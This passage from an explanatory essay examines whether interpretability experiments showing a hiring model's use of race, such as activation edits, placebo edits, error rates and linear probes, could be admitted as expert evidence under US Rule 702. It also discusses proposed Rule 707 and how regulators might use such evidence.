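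The sentence as written probably fails the last requirement. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. The expert observed that an edit reduced a difference in rejection rates, but concluded that the direction represents race, that the model normally uses it, and that this use caused the rejections. Unless the report supports each of these three claims separately, the opinion may be unreliable even if the method is reliable.

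### A sentence that could survive

The expert could write this instead:

"I ran version 3.1 of the model, with the employer's prompt, on 4,000 applications the employer received in 2025. Moving activations to the midpoint of a direction computed from the listed names reduced the gap in rejection rates between Black and White applicants from 10 percentage points to 3."

A second expert with the same weights, code and applications could repeat the experiment and should get nearly the same figures. Mahale's results are less damaging here because they concern the search for a circuit, whereas this sentence gives the effect of one fully specified edit. The first expert might still have tried fifty edits and reported the best. To answer that objection, the first expert could choose the edit before looking at these applications, then repeat the experiment with other defensible sets of names, layers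 and midpoints.

Mahale proposes a rule for such comparisons, meant for documents filed with regulators. The evidence is stable enough to file if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible analyses that give the most common conclusion and α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With α = 0.2, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. If the gap shrank in 46 of 50 versions of the applicant's experiment, π* would be 0.92. A judge wouldn't have to use this rule, but the figure would be more informative than a single result.

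The narrower sentence proves less, so the applicant's lawyers have to show why it matters. It best supports the argument that the edited model is a less discriminatory alternative, because it describes the edit's effect on selection. In a disparate treatment claim, it could add to the evidence from a matched-pair audit by helping to show how the name affected the result.

### What an error rate would mean

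A laboratory can measure a drug test's error rate by running the test on samples with known contents. Nobody knows in advance whether an employer's model uses race, so an error rate for this experiment is harder to define. At least three quantities could be called its error rate.

Sampling error is the simplest kind of error. Suppose the edit changed 240 of the 4,000 decisions. Among Black applicants, 150 rejections became recommendations and 30 recommendations became rejections. Among White applicants, 20 rejections became recommendations and 40 recommendations became rejections. The gap in recommendation rates fell by 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 8.5. The interval shows how much the result might vary in another sample of similar applications, but not whether the edit changed the model's representation of race, class or something else.

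A placebo edit tests whether an edit with no special connection to race would do as well. The expert could compute 199 directions from random splits of names within each race, scale each one so that its edit moves activations as far as the real edit does, and measure how much each reduces the gap. If k of the placebos reduce it by at least 7 points, the placebo error rate is

p = (k + 1) ÷ (199 + 1)

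With k = 0 this is 0.5%, and with k = 9 it is 5%. Each placebo has to be chosen by the same procedure as the real direction. If the expert searched a thousand directions for the one that best closed the gap, the expert must also search a thousand directions for each placebo, using names with shuffled race labels. Otherwise the real direction could beat the placebos just because it was chosen from many more candidates.

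A small p-value does not mean that the expert's conclusion is probably right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 screening models use race, and a method detects 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It flags 125 models, and 45 of those, or 36%, don't use race. Placebo tests that split names at random also can't rule out that the model is responding to the class a name suggests rather than to race.

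The closest equivalent to testing a laboratory on known samples would be to test an expert on models with known answers. Researchers could train some copies of a screening model to penalise applicants by race and others to penalise only a correlated characteristic such as class, then have the expert examine them without being told which was which. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that part of this is feasible. If the expert wrongly reported a racial penalty in 2 of 50 models that had none, the estimated false-positive rate would be 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The employer could also object that a penalty learned from ordinary data may look different from a planted one.

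### Getting hold of the right model

All of these experiments require the model's weights. The applicant can demand them in discovery, but the employer may rent the model from a vendor, which may itself rent it from an AI company. She would then have to subpoena a company that isn't a party to the case, and the judge would weigh her need against the burden on that company.

Trade secrets usually don't block disclosure entirely in federal court. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. For example, the expert might work on a computer in the vendor's office, or send code for the vendor to run and receive only the results. Sending code protects the weights better, but the expert must then trust the vendor to run the right model and return every result. A neutral expert appointed by the court could check that the vendor did both. A protective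 order might also prevent the expert from publishing the experiment, which would make peer review and independent replication harder.

The vendor must also still have the version of the model that made the decision. The group of older applicants in Mobley's case goes back to 2020, and a vendor could have replaced its model many times since then. Editing the current version shows little about a rejection by an earlier one. Companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but the vendor may have deleted the model long before an applicant learns that it screened her. To reproduce a decision, an expert may need the weights, the prompt, the software version and any random settings.

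The model is also only part of the product. A vendor may add instructions, search the applicant's documents for relevant passages, filter the model's answers, and convert them into a score. Recruiters may then overrule that score. If an edit to the model produces 120 more recommendations for Black applicants and recruiters interview one in four of the people recommended, the edit leads to about 30 more interviews for Black applicants. If the employer has a fixed number of interview slots, those interviews replace interviews with other applicants. The expert should test the edit inside the whole product wherever possible, and otherwise limit the opinion to the model's recommendations.

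Human review can mean that a recommendation did not cause a rejection, but an employer that argues this has to show that the review was real. Mobley's overnight rejection, for example, makes careful human review of that application seem unlikely.

### When the employer says it erased race

An employer's expert might use the same kind of evidence to testify that "we erased race from the model, so race could not have affected the decision". Rule 702 applies in the same way, but this claim is harder to support than the applicant's because the expert would have to rule out every route by which race could affect the output.

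A defensible claim would be that, after a specified edit, linear probes at a specified layer could no longer predict race better than chance on new applications. This would not show that the edit removed all information about race, because a nonlinear probe might still recover it, as one did in Kim and colleagues' X-ray models. An audit of the whole product's decisions would help the employer more.

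If the employer introduced the edit in 2026, it is no defence to a rejection in 2025. Rule 407 generally bars evidence of later repairs as proof of fault, so the applicant may be unable to present the edit as an admission that the earlier model discriminated. The rule allows such evidence for other purposes, including to show that a precaution was feasible if the other side disputes this. If the employer denies that any less discriminatory model was practical, the applicant might therefore be able to use the edit to show that one was.

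A company that keeps its bias tests confidential as legal advice, as Workday has done, may lose some of that protection if it presents only the favourable tests in court. The applicant could then argue that fairness requires the company to disclose the unfavourable ones on the same subject.

Because the applicant bears the burden of proof, the employer may not need to prove anything about erasure. The employer's expert can instead try to show that placebo edits close the gap equally well, or that the applicant's edit also changes the model's estimates of education. Either result could persuade a judge to exclude the applicant's expert report, or a jury to give it little weight.

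### Why proposed Rule 707 matters only at the edge

Rule 702 already covers a human expert who relies on an AI tool. If the applicant's expert used a language model to label sparse autoencoder features, for instance, the expert would have to show that the labels were reliable. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses AI output that a party offers without an expert, when the same opinion from a person would fall under Rule 702. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence presented by someone who only "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

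An interpretability experiment almost always needs an expert to explain it, so Rule 707 would rarely apply. It could apply if a human resources manager presented an automated report that a model "does not use race", or if the employer offered the model's low score as evidence that the applicant was unqualified. When the applicant offers the same score to prove that the model rejected her, she isn't relying on it as an expert opinion, so the rule shouldn't prevent her from using it.

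The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's 2026 agenda book records two public hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

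On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. It revised the draft and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. The new draft refers to evidence produced by artificial intelligence instead of "machine-generated" evidence, and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would normally have to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

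According to the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. But validation studies that show a low error rate can overcome this. A good account of a model's internals could therefore help someone who wants a court to rely on the model's output, but it wouldn't be essential. The note also suggests that judges ask whether tests resemble the case at hand, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system. These questions are also useful for an activation edit, even though Rule 702 would govern it.

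Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the proposed rule could not take effect for more than three years. Before the advisory committee's autumn meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, asked it to consider whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). The committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

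Solum (2026) reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* that Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap another way, by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, so under Bellin's proposal a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Bellin thinks the existing rules are adequate for experts who rely on AI, so his proposal would also leave the applicant's report to Rule 702.

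### Judges and regulators without the same filter

It is unclear whether any court or regulator has relied on evidence from a model's activations. The main rulings so far in Mobley v. Workday concern whether the claims could proceed, who could join them and what Workday must disclose. None required the judge to decide whether an experiment on a model's internals was reliable.

Many European courts would approach the applicant's report differently. In Germany, for example, judges evaluate evidence freely and normally appoint the technical expert themselves. Civil cases have no jury to protect from unreliable testimony, so a judge might read the report and give its broad conclusion little weight instead of excluding it. A court-appointed expert could ask for further experiments, such as placebo edits, before the judge decides.

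Regulators can often use evidence more freely as well. A US agency can treat an activation edit as a reason to investigate without first satisfying Rule 702, though it would have to meet that rule if it offered the experiment through an expert at a federal trial. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation covering the system's "general logic". Mahale considers circuit analysis an obvious source for such documents, but argues that a filing has value only if a second analyst would file something compatible. A regulator could test this by having two teams analyze the same model and report their findings before either sees the other's work.
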